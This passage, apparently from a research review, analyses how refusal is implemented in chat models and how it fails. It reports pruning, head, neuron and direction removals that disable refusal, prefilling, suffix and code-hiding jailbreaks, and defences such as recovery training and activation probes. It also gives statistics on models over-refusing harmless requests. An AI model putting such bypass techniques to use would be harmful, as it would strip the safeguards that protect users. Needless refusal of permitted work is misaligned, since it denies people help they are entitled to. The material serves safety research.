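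Refusal may also depend on only part of what the model represents about a request. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests that led to opposite moral judgements and swapped parts of OLMo-3-7B's activations between them. Swapping 16 dimensions related to morality reproduced 66% of the full swap's effect on moral judgement, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. With only 42 pairs, this difference is uncertain. A similar test in Llama-3.1-8B gave 79% for judgement and 85% for refusal, so the weaker effect on refusal is not a general feature of chat models.

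A stronger link between recognising harm and refusing would not fix every failure, because persuasion and requests hidden in code can weaken the harm signal itself. If Latent Guard's results for Llama 3 and Qwen2 are a fair guide, acting on the harm signal would catch only 55% to 59% of the undisguised harmful requests that these models accept.

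## Which components carry refusal, and how the training method changes them

A direction in the residual stream is a pattern of activity that some parts of the model must produce. The candidates are the attention heads and MLPs in each layer, and the weights that determine what they do. Researchers have looked for refusal in individual weights, neurons and attention heads, and each time they traced much of it to a small share of them.

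### Removing weights

*Pruning* means setting some of a model's weights to zero, usually to make the model smaller. One common way to estimate which weights can be spared is to multiply each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, then take the absolute value. The result is roughly how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 3 scores 0.3, so removing the smaller weight would change the loss about 30 times as much.

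A weight's score depends on the text used to compute the loss. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored the weights of two Llama 2 chat models twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary instructions. When they removed the weights that mattered most for refusals, the 7-billion-parameter model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six benchmarks also fell from 58% to about 35%, slightly below the 37.5% or so expected from guessing. Many of the weights that matter most for refusals are evidently also needed for general competence.

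The researchers then kept the weights that mattered for ordinary answers. Removing less than 3% of the weights brought the attack success rate close to 100%, with accuracy still above 50%. They describe the loss of general ability as mild, but a drop from 58% to 50% would remove nearly 40% of the model's margin over guessing. They also counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of the counted successes may have been useless answers.

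The second experiment gives better evidence that refusal is separable. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple matrices, here called *ranks*, each of which responds to one input direction and writes along one output direction. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks (about 2.5%) disabled most refusals. In one case, the model did not refuse 71% of direct harmful requests, while its accuracy stayed at 58%.

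Freezing these safety-critical weights did little to preserve refusal when the model was fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples. The ASR was 94% with none of them frozen and 89% with 67% frozen. Freezing helped more with only ten examples, cutting the ASR from 53% to 23%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. Pruning therefore identifies weights that refusal depends on, but fine-tuning can undo refusal by changing other weights.

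### What safety training adds

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) measured how safety training changes a model's weights by subtracting the weights before training from those after it. They worked mainly with a small transformer trained on an artificial language. Each input combined an operation with an object, and the combination determined whether it was safe, just as "design" is harmless when applied to a bicycle but not to a bomb. They compared supervised training, DPO and *unlearning*, which directly makes the unsafe answer less probable.

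With each method, the change in the MLP weights clearly affected the processing of unsafe inputs and barely affected that of safe ones. Its output lay mostly along directions that the original weights hardly used. In effect, safety training added a small transformation active mainly on unsafe inputs. Inputs designed to imitate successful jailbreaks largely failed to activate this transformation because they produced internal activity much like that of safe inputs.

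As safety training went on, a single direction came to account for nearly 62% of the variance in activations on unsafe inputs, compared with 12% on safe ones. This resembles the refusal direction in chat models, but the set-up made such a result likely because the model had to answer every unsafe input with the same special token. Real refusals are far less uniform.

Jain and colleagues found similar separation between safe and unsafe inputs in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For these models, however, they compared the pre-trained versions with the finished chat versions, so the difference included everything learned in chat training. They also have stronger evidence that safety training makes a specific change than that the change is small.

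### Copying activity between models

Pruning tests whether a model can refuse without certain parts, while *activation patching* can test whether certain parts are enough to produce a refusal. Researchers run a model on an input and save the activity of the parts they want to study. They then run the same model on a different input, or a different model on the same input, and replace the activity of those parts with the saved values. If the output moves towards that of the first run, the parts carry some of what made the two runs differ.

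Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, adapted this to whole answers. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to follow instructions, then made a safer version of each with DPO. They ranked the *neurons*, the individual units inside the MLPs, by how much their activity differed between the two versions. At every token, they copied the activity of the top-ranked neurons from the safer version into the instruction-tuned version before it generated the next token.

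Copying about 20,000 neurons restored over 90% of the safer version's safety score. These made up 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers had no such effect.

The 90% figure includes safety the model had before patching. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful prompts, Gemma scored −8.2 before patching and −12.6 after, compared with −13.6 for the safer version (lower is safer). The patched score is 93% of the safer version's, but patching produced only 81% of the improvement from −8.2 to −13.6. On HarmBench, patching produced between 71% and 82% of the improvement across the three models. These are still large effects for so few neurons.

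The training method also limited where the change could occur. Chen and colleagues trained only a set of multipliers on the MLP neurons, so that each neuron would keep its original meaning. The attention weights stayed fixed, so the experiment can't show how much of the change ordinary training would have made there.

Many of these neurons also ranked among the most important for helpfulness, so they don't form a separate safety module. Activating the shared neurons the way helpfulness training does made the models less safe, and activating them the way safety training does made the models less helpful.

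### Attention heads

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied two Llama and two Qwen chat models. For each of 50 harmful requests, they ranked the attention heads by the size of their contribution along the refusal direction, then disabled the highest-ranked ones. Disabling even a moderate number made harmful answers much more common. In one example, Llama 3 8B normally refused a request but answered it in detail with 50 of its 1,024 heads disabled. In Llama 2, some heads ranked near the top for every request.

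The researchers chose the heads for what they write along the refusal direction, so disabling them is largely another way of removing that direction. The result therefore doesn't independently confirm the work on refusal directions, but it does show that a fairly small set of heads supplies enough of the direction for its loss to matter.

Disabling many more heads, around 200, damaged the models, and their outputs became very short or incoherent. The share of replies in which the older Qwen model said it didn't understand rose from zero with 50 heads disabled to 46% with 200.

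A head can contain information about harm without being important for refusal. In the Llama 2 study, more than half of the heads distinguished harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the most accurate heads weakened refusal less than removing the weights that Wei and colleagues had isolated, when both removals reduced general ability by the same amount.

The smallest component reported so far is a single neuron. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) found in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that one neuron is enough to disable most refusals in seven chat models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

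### A bottleneck is not the whole mechanism

These numbers can all be true, even though they look inconsistent, because they count different things and come from different kinds of experiments. A head or a neuron involves many weights, and 3% of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter model is about 200 million weights. In some experiments, researchers look for parts whose loss stops refusal, while in others they look for parts whose activity is enough to restore it.

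Suppose 1,000 neurons each add 0.01 to a signal, for a total of 10, and a later component triggers a refusal whenever the total is above 6. Disabling that component stops refusal, and so does disabling at least 400 of the neurons. Restoring refusal in a model without the signal requires copying the activity of at least 601 neurons. The same mechanism can therefore appear to involve 1, 400 or 601 components, depending on the test.

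The later component in this example is a *bottleneck*. Refusal has to pass through it, but it does not recognise harm by itself or write the reply. A small bottleneck makes refusal less durable because it gives an attacker a small target, but it is only weak evidence of how much of the model takes part in refusing. An intervention can also push one part far outside its normal range and override many others, even if that part normally plays only a modest role.

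In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban similarly accept that localised components are evidence that some refusal behaviour is modular, but warn that this does not show "that safety as a whole is merely an appended filter". The overlap with helpfulness and general competence supports their caution, as does the earlier result that Llama 2, with its refusal direction removed, still avoided most harmful behaviour when the system prompt included an instruction to do so.

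### Three training methods on the same base models

Most of these studies examine finished models, so they can't show whether refusal depends on a few components because of the training method or because of the underlying model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) addresses this by applying three training methods to the same base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B). The first is ordinary supervised training. The second, *reasoning-augmented* training, is also supervised, but its examples include written reasoning about whether the request is harmful. The third, *odds ratio preference optimisation* (ORPO), uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

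For the two supervised methods, the researchers used 16,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so they matched the BeaverTails prompts with the original dataset, which gave 11,179 training prompts. The paper does not mention any Alpaca instructions in this set. If there were none, every ORPO example concerned safety, compared with a fifth of the examples for the other methods. A difference between the two supervised methods is therefore easier to attribute to the training method than a difference between either one and ORPO.

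The researchers measured ASR on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 adversarial prompts, and on 420 StrongREJECT prompts that cover direct requests and six kinds of attack. They measured over-refusal on 250 harmless XSTest prompts.

| Base model | Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | Supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
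| | Reasoning-augmented | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | Supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Reasoning-augmented | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | Supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | Reasoning-augmented | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

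ORPO gave the lowest ASR on both tests in every model, though in Qwen3 its StrongREJECT result was too close to that of reasoning-augmented training to tell which was lower. Ordinary supervised training caused the most over-refusal in all three models. The trade-off between blocking attacks and answering harmless prompts was clearest in Gemma. After reasoning-augmented training, it refused almost no harmless prompts, but more than a third of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded. ORPO stopped nearly all of those attacks but made the model refuse almost a third of the harmless prompts.

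### How far the refusal signal spreads

To find out which components mattered, Nguyen and colleagues patched activity from harmless requests into runs on harmful ones. For each run, they took the score of the refusal token minus the score of the compliance token, which we can call s. The effect of a component was

effect = (s_patched − s_harmful) / (s_harmless − s_harmful).

If s is 4 on the harmful request, −6 on the harmless one and 1 after patching, the effect is (1 − 4) / (−6 − 4) = 0.3. Replacing that component's activity moves s 30% of the way to its value on the harmless request. A component with a positive effect supports refusal, and one with a negative effect works against it.

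In Llama, the strongest component after supervised training was an attention head that suppressed refusal, with an effect of −0.33. After reasoning-augmented training, one MLP had an effect of 0.90. After ORPO, the effects were spread more evenly over several MLPs. In Gemma, the effects were fairly even after both supervised training and ORPO, between 0.24 and 0.47 for every component tested. After reasoning-augmented training, they were uneven and largest in MLPs. In Qwen3, MLPs dominated under all three methods.

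Which components matter therefore depends on both the training method and the base model. Attention heads had only a minor role in Qwen3, so the 50-head result may not hold for chat models in general.

How spread out refusal appears also depends on the measure. Nguyen and colleagues measured the size of the refusal direction at each layer. In Llama and Qwen3, it peaked in the middle layers after supervised training but rose gradually after reasoning-augmented training, which they interpret as a more distributed signal. Yet a single MLP near the end of the reasoning-trained Llama had an effect of 0.90, so a direction can build up over many layers and still depend heavily on one component.

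The component tests covered only the five layers with the strongest effects in each model, so an even spread of effects within those layers doesn't show that refusal is spread across the whole network. In Gemma, replacing any one of these components moved the model at least 24% of the way. That doesn't fit the paper's description of Gemma's even pattern as redundant, because replacing one of several true backups should change very little.

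The researchers also connect these patterns to the attacks each model resists. Qwen3, whose refusal relies on MLPs, resisted role-play attacks well but did worse against requests in encoded text. That weakness may have little to do with its refusal components, because the base model already had an ASR of over 70% on both kinds of encoded request.

### Three goals that no method met together

Nguyen and colleagues want safety training to meet three goals: refusal should not depend too heavily on a few components, steering a model towards refusal should leave its general ability intact, and small local edits should be able to correct mistakes such as over-refusal. They conclude that none of the three methods met all three goals, and call this result a *trilemma*.

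In steering experiments, adding the refusal direction at selected layers of the reasoning-trained Gemma cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 36.0% to 17.2%, with almost no change in accuracy on 200 MMLU questions. A similar intervention in the supervised Qwen3 cut the attack success rate from 32.8% to 5.6%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 59.0% to 30.0%. In all three Llama models, strong steering reduced MMLU accuracy to between 0% and 4%. This is far below chance, so these models had stopped producing usable answers.

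The case against ORPO is weaker than Nguyen and colleagues suggest. They say that its over-refusal in Gemma fails the second goal, but they define that goal as preserving ability under steering, and this model did preserve it. Steering it away from refusal also cut over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while the ASR rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. The narrower edit to a single attention head failed, and over-refusal rose slightly after it. The main objection to reasoning-augmented training, that writing out the reasoning makes each answer take more compute, also falls outside the three goals.

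The researchers tried single-head edits in only three of the nine trained models, none of them trained with reasoning. Their measurements were also noisy. At zero steering strength, which should leave a model unchanged, the ORPO version of Qwen3 scored 49.5% on the MMLU questions in one setup and 57.0% in another. Between two runs of the same Gemma model, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

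The trilemma is therefore best read as a description of these nine models, all with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and not as a trade-off that every training method must face. The paper appeared as a preprint in September 2026, so other groups have had little time to check it. It did not test PPO and similar methods, or preference training combined with written reasoning.

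## Methods meant to make refusal deeper

If refusal fails because training mainly changes the first few tokens, training that also changes later tokens should make it fail less often. Each proposed remedy therefore tests this explanation as well as defending against attacks. A lower attack success rate doesn't confirm the explanation by itself, because a separate filter on the model's output would also lower it. The most informative remedies let the model refuse later in an answer and change little else. If the explanation is right, they should help most against attacks that work by getting the model past the first few tokens without a refusal.

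### Training on answers that turn back

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on *recovery examples*, in which a harmful answer breaks off, often in mid-sentence, and a refusal follows. Let x be a harmful request, h a harmful answer to it and r a refusal. Let x′ be an ordinary request and y′ the answer that the chat model originally gave. The training minimises

α × average of [−log P(r | x, h₁ … h_k)] + (1 − α) × average of [−log P(y′ | x′)],

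with α = 0.2. The first term makes a refusal more likely after k tokens of the harmful answer, and the second keeps the model's ordinary answers as they were. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful part. Half the time k is 0, which gives a normal refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. About a quarter of the examples therefore turn back after more than 50 tokens.

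The safety data consisted of only 256 harmful requests, none of which appeared in the test sets. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a jailbroken copy of it wrote the harmful answers. The researchers had no access to Meta's original training data, so they applied the method to the finished chat model. They expect that building it into safety training from the start would work better.

| Test | ASR before | ASR after | Reduction |
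|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens fixed | 42.1% | 2.8% | 93% |
| 40 tokens fixed | 57.0% | 4.5% | 92% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% | 50% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% | 71% |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% | 79% |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% | 99% |

The model's general quality hardly changed. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

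The improvement under prefilling is good evidence that the original model failed there because it hadn't been trained to return to refusing after a harmful opening. A different model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, wrote the harmful openings for the test, so Llama can't simply have memorised them. But the recovery examples closely imitate a prefilling attack, so the method should perform best against this kind of attack.

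The smaller improvement against optimised suffixes suggests that these attacks do more than get past the opening. A suffix stays in the model's input throughout the answer, so it could weaken refusal at the position where the model should turn back. Arditi and colleagues had found one suffix that suppressed the refusal direction, which would have this effect. The suffix test was also harder, because Qi and colleagues optimised new suffixes against the retrained model and reported the three most successful of ten runs, whereas the prefilled openings stayed the same. However, the suffix search used its standard objective and wasn't adapted to stop the model from turning back.

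Some of the improvement may come from extra safety training of any kind, since half the safety examples were ordinary refusals. The table compares the retrained model with the original. A stricter comparison would use a third model trained on the same 256 requests with k always set to 0.

### Where recovery training stops working

Zhang and colleagues, who developed Any-Depth Alignment, tested this method independently. When the first 500 tokens of the response were fixed as harmful text, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model almost never refused before recovery training. Afterwards it refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such training "merely pushes the failure point deeper". That seems too harsh for this model. If its training also used openings of up to 100 tokens, what it learned carried over to openings five times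 as long, though not reliably.

The other results are less encouraging. Under AutoDAN, an automated attack that rewrites the prompt, Gemma's attack success rate was 92% before recovery training and 94% after it. Either this attack doesn't depend on shallow refusal, or the training didn't make Gemma recover when the prompt itself was adversarial. Recovery training helped Llama 2 against the same group of attacks, but it also made Llama 2 refuse more harmless requests. Gemma didn't have this problem. It refused 14.0% of the harmless XSTest requests before the training and 12.8% after it.

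Recovery is also easy to undo. After 50 steps of LoRA training on Alpaca, the retrained Gemma's refusal rate with 100 fixed tokens fell from about 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues reported that their retrained Llama 2 lost less safety than the original when fine-tuned on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data still made their model unsafe, although in several cases its attack success rate stayed below the original's. The Gemma and Llama 2 results on harmless data are compatible if ordinary fine-tuning first damages recovery from harmful openings and only later damages refusal of direct requests.

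Training can make refusal deeper without making it more durable. Recovery training changes what the model does at later positions, but the new behaviour seems as easy to train away as the old one. The constrained fine-tuning objective addresses durability by protecting the opening tokens of the response during further fine-tuning, but it works only if the person doing the fine-tuning agrees to use it.

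### Checking the answer as the model writes it

Any-Depth Alignment leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds regular checks while the model is answering. It has two versions, both of which insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn.

The first version, called *rethinking*, pauses the answer at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and copies the conversation so far. It inserts the markers into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and stops the answer. If not, it discards the copy and the model continues the original answer.

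The second version passes the activations at the inserted markers to a linear probe, which classifies the answer so far as harmful or harmless without waiting for the model to write anything. Zhang and colleagues trained the probes on about 30,000 conversations and tested them on other datasets, using models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. The probes identified harmful answers in the validation data with over 99.5% accuracy, but they did worse when given the activations at the last token of the answer instead of at an inserted marker.

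The next table gives results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The first column of figures is the range over four benchmarks.

| Method | Refusals with 500 harmful tokens fixed | Harmless XSTest requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate 12B model | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |

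The probe's 0.4% false-alarm rate counts only the harmless requests that the probe flagged. The chat model would still refuse some harmless requests on its own, so adding the probe doesn't reduce over-refusal from 14.0% to 0.4%.

Fine-tuning also weakened the probe much less than it weakened refusal. After 1,000 steps on harmless data, the probe still detected over 99% of the harmful answers with 100 tokens fixed. After training on harmful data, it detected about 90% in Gemma and nearly all in Llama 2. This agrees with the earlier evidence that fine-tuning can remove refusal while leaving much of the harm signal intact.

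These two versions support different conclusions. The probe works well as a defence, but it would work whether or not shallow training caused the original failure. It shows that a classifier can detect harm in the model's activations late in an answer, but not that the model would act on that information.

Rethinking is closer to a causal test. It leaves the harmful text in the context and the weights unchanged, but repeats the markers that precede a new reply. If refusal training mainly taught the model to refuse at the start of a turn, recreating that start should restore refusal. In Claude Sonnet 4, rethinking raised the refusal rate to over 95%, even with 500 harmful tokens in the context. The markers may not be the whole reason, because Kwon restored refusal in a small model even with an average state from harmless requests. A good control would insert text that is equally disruptive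 but unrelated to the start of a turn.

Zhang and colleagues also tested four automated attacks that work through the prompt. The probe cut the attacks' average success rate on Gemma from over 50% to 2%. But these attacks targeted the chat model, and the main experiments include none aimed at the probe. An attacker who knew about the probe could search for prompts that produce a harmful answer and keep the probe's score low.

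Each check takes only about 25 milliseconds, even in a long answer, but the operator has to choose to run it. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the checks out.

### Forcing a good first token

Another approach leaves the opening's great influence in place and uses it for defence. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fix the first token of every answer, harmless or not, to one that the model often uses to begin a refusal. To find these tokens, they collected 72 refusals from each model and counted the opening tokens. Llama 2 began 87.5% of its refusals with "I". Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and four much larger models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, began all of theirs with "I".

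"I" is a good choice because it can start both a refusal ("I cannot help with that") and an answer ("I'm glad you asked!"). The model can still answer a harmless request, but a prompt can no longer make it begin with "Sure".

Across eight attacks with 50 prompts each, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 78.5% to 8% in Vicuna-7B, from 50.8% to 15% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 11% to 1% in Llama 2 7B. The researchers scored answers by searching for refusal phrases. Two people then checked 50 supposedly harmless answers from each model and found no harmful continuations. The method did much worse against ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside a task such as completing a story or some code. This attack still succeeded 46% of the time on Vicuna and 38% on Qwen.

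Gu and colleagues describe the effect on harmless requests as small, which is true for three of the four models, but Gemma's refusals on XSTest rose from 12.0% to 20.8%. The forced token also lowered Qwen's score on a coding test from 72.0% to 63.4%, even after the researchers removed the extra introductory text. Arithmetic scores barely changed.

One control helps explain why the method works. Under PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, Vicuna gave harmful answers 88% of the time. Forcing the answer to start with "Hi" lowered the rate to 46%, and forcing it to start with "I" lowered the rate to 6%. About half the benefit therefore came from replacing the opening with a neutral word, and the rest from using a word that often begins a refusal. In Llama 2, "Hi" made no difference and "I" lowered the rate from 18% to zero.

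The researchers interpret this as the token activating a safety mechanism that the model learned in training. The control supports only the narrower claim that the first token has a large influence on the rest of the response, because "I" is also a more natural start to a refusal than "Hi" in ordinary text. It provides little evidence about the depth of refusal, since the method leaves the model's behaviour at later positions unchanged.

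Gu and colleagues tested attacks that took their defence into account. One prompt told the model to avoid common refusal words, and it failed on both models they tried. They also optimised suffixes to make the model follow the forced "I" with a friendly, willing phrase. These attacks failed on all four models, but the researchers optimised the suffixes only on Llama 2 and reused them on the others, so they directly tested only Llama 2. The test also used only 20 prompts.

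In the printed example, Llama 2 begins "I'm happy to help! However," and then refuses. Even without recovery training, Llama 2 could sometimes refuse after a willing opening several tokens long, at least when it had written the opening itself and the opening contained nothing harmful.

### Moving the decision

Ma and colleagues' *SHALLOWDEFEND* trains models that also rely on an early decision, which the models write out after briefly assessing the user's intent. The method is meant to defend against attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages so that none of them looks alarming on its own.

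Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning with two kinds of reward. In the *label* version, the model earns 1 if it writes a reply and its decision in the last turn matches the known type of conversation, and 0 otherwise. This version needs no judge model. In the *judge* version, a classifier scores the reply, and the model may also redirect the user to something safe. The table shows the share of safe answers on five sets of multi-turn attacks and on attacks written by people, as well as over-refusal on two sets of harmless requests.

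| Model | Version | Safe, average | Safe, human-written attacks | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| | Label prompt only | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| | Trained, label reward | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| | Trained, judge reward | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
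| | Label prompt only | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| | Trained, label reward | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| | Trained, judge reward | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The gains in safety are large, but so is the increase in over-refusal. With the label reward, Qwen's over-refusal more than tripled on both tests, though Ma and colleagues call the increase modest. Some of the improvement in safety must come from a greater tendency to refuse anything that looks risky.

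In a further experiment, the researchers trained Llama with the assessment but not the decision. Safety dropped on every test, and on the human-written attacks it fell below that of the original model. Removing the assessment but keeping the decision did much less damage. An explicit decision therefore seems to matter more than the reasoning before it.

In the second, they overwrote the decision. Forcing a decision to refuse made even the untrained models reply safely every time. Forcing a decision to comply made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained ones stayed fairly safe. If the decision alone controlled the reply, the trained models should have become just as unsafe, so training must also have changed how those models write the reply. This weakens the claim that the defence works entirely through the decision.

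The defence remains shallow even after the model has decided to refuse. Ma and colleagues forced models to decide to refuse, then made their replies begin with the first tokens of a harmful answer. A handful of these tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama held up better and lost its safety gradually, while the trained Qwen behaved much like the untrained one once the opening was long enough. They acknowledge that their method does not protect against someone who can write into the model's answer. Their attack conversations also follow fixed scripts, and they leave attackers who adapt to the defence as an open problem.

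These results support the idea that a model's reply depends heavily on an early commitment. They don't show whether spreading refusal over more positions would make it stronger, because the method is designed to do the opposite.

### Rewarding the model for breaking off

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, also train models to switch to refusing after they have started to comply, but with reinforcement learning instead of written examples. They propose that a model's internal representation of a request's harmful intent fades once it starts to comply. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, a probe trained at the end of the request distinguished harmful from safe requests with over 98% accuracy. When the researchers forced the response to begin with "Sure, here is", the probe's accuracy fell to about 50%, or chance.

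They call this *semantic representation decay*, but the experiment doesn't show that the information disappeared. A probe trained at one position can fail at another because the model represents the same information differently there. Any-Depth Alignment trained its probes on examples from many positions, and they detected harm almost perfectly deep into an answer. The harm signal probably changes form as the answer goes on, and the inserted markers may also make it easier to detect.

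The method, *TSC-GRPO*, has two stages. In the first, Zhou and colleagues train a new probe to produce a similar vector for a harmful request however it appears, whether alone, with an adversarial suffix, or followed by part of a harmful answer. In the second, the chat model starts from such risky contexts and writes several continuations of each. For every token t, the penalty is

max(0, cos(gₜ, z) − τ),

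where z is the probe's vector for the original request, gₜ is its vector at that token, and τ is a threshold. The penalties add up over the continuation. With a similarity of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.2, each token costs 0.5. A harmful continuation of 200 tokens would then cost 100, while one that turned to a refusal after ten tokens would cost only 5, provided that the similarity dropped below the threshold at that point. A general reward model scores the quality of the text as well, so that the model can't avoid the penalty by writing nothing.

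Unlike ordinary RLHF, this method regularly starts the model partway through a harmful answer and gives it a higher reward for abandoning that answer. When the researchers set the weight of the harm penalty to zero, the model became much more vulnerable to optimised suffixes. Starting from harmful openings therefore isn't enough if the reward doesn't penalise harm.

The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench for three kinds of attack, before and after this training.

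| Model | Fixed opening | Optimised suffix | Request hidden in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.1% → 0% | 47.8% → 18.6% | 80.2% → 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.2% → 0% | 73.9% → 17.9% | 96.4% → 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6% → 0% | 43.5% → 1.4% | 93.3% → 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.4% → 0% | 23.9% → 0% | 74.6% → 25.4% |

Like training on recovery examples, training models to turn back almost stopped harmful openings from working but helped less against some other attacks. In all four models, about a quarter of the requests hidden in code still succeeded. That fits Chua and colleagues' finding that hiding a request in code suppresses the harm signal itself, since a model can't turn back from an answer it doesn't represent as harmful, however deep its training goes.

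I think this shared pattern is the best support the remedies give to the causal claim. Two quite different training methods taught models to turn back, and both nearly removed the weakness we would most directly expect if refusal is shallow. The figures for attacks other than fixed openings need some caution, because Zhou and colleagues took the "before" values from other papers, which may not have used exactly the same conditions.

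They also report that TSC-GRPO survives harmful fine-tuning. After training on 100 harmful examples, their Llama 2 had an ASR of 1.8%, compared with 88.9% for the ordinary chat model. The comparison figures are identical to those of Qi and colleagues, so they seem to come from that paper. Someone should repeat both runs side by side before anyone relies on the difference.

The reward also conflicts with the method's stated aim. Zhou and colleagues want the model's activations to keep representing the request as harmful whatever it writes, including a refusal. But the penalty ends only when the activations stop matching the request's vector. If the match lasted through a refusal, each token of the refusal would be penalized as much as each token of a compliant answer. The training could therefore reward a model for changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects the harm.

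Scores in arithmetic, coding and truthfulness changed by less than four points. None of those tests measures over-refusal, and the main results don't include a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The evaluation used established attacks that were not designed to defeat this training.

### Training without the refusal direction

The remedies so far concern which parts of the answer refusal training affects. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2024), by Yu, Do and colleagues, instead addresses refusal's reliance on a single direction in the model's activations. The researchers removed this direction during fine-tuning and trained the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. To succeed, the model has to refuse without relying on that direction.

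Yu and colleagues argue that many prompt-based attacks work by suppressing the refusal direction, so removing it during training imitates those attacks without having to search for actual attack prompts. They reported that three chat models trained this way became much more robust to a range of attacks. This supports the view that those attacks succeed partly by suppressing the direction, but it doesn't show whether refusal depends too heavily on the first few output tokens.

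The training can also leave a new weak point, because a model that no longer depends on the old refusal direction may come to depend on another. Wollschläger and colleagues found independent refusal directions, which is evidence that this could happen. An adaptive test would search the retrained model for a new refusal direction and remove it, and anyone with the weights could run such a search.

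### Leaving out the knowledge

All these methods try to stop a model from using knowledge it has. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tests a way to keep a model from acquiring some of that knowledge. The researchers removed text related to biological threats from the pre-training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The resulting models had much less knowledge of the subject but showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

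The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This isn't directly comparable with the six updates that disabled refusal in Llama 2, because one experiment measures knowledge and the other willingness to answer. Still, the difference fits the idea that fine-tuning restores harmful answers quickly because the model already has the knowledge. If a model lacks that knowledge, removing refusal leaves it willing to answer but less able to do so, and an attacker has to teach it the subject.

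Filtering covers fewer kinds of harm than refusal. It suits specialised knowledge that developers can recognise in the data and remove without making the model much less useful. It does little to prevent threats, harassment or fraud, which mostly need ordinary language skills. O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a model connected to a search tool could regain some of the knowledge that filtering had removed.

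## Reasoning models and deployed systems

Most experiments so far have used small open chat models that start their reply immediately after reading the request. Many of the systems people use in late 2026 write out a chain of reasoning first, so the first token they produce is no longer the first token of the answer. Companies also run their models alongside other software that can block a request or a reply regardless of what the model would do.

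### Where a reasoning model decides to refuse

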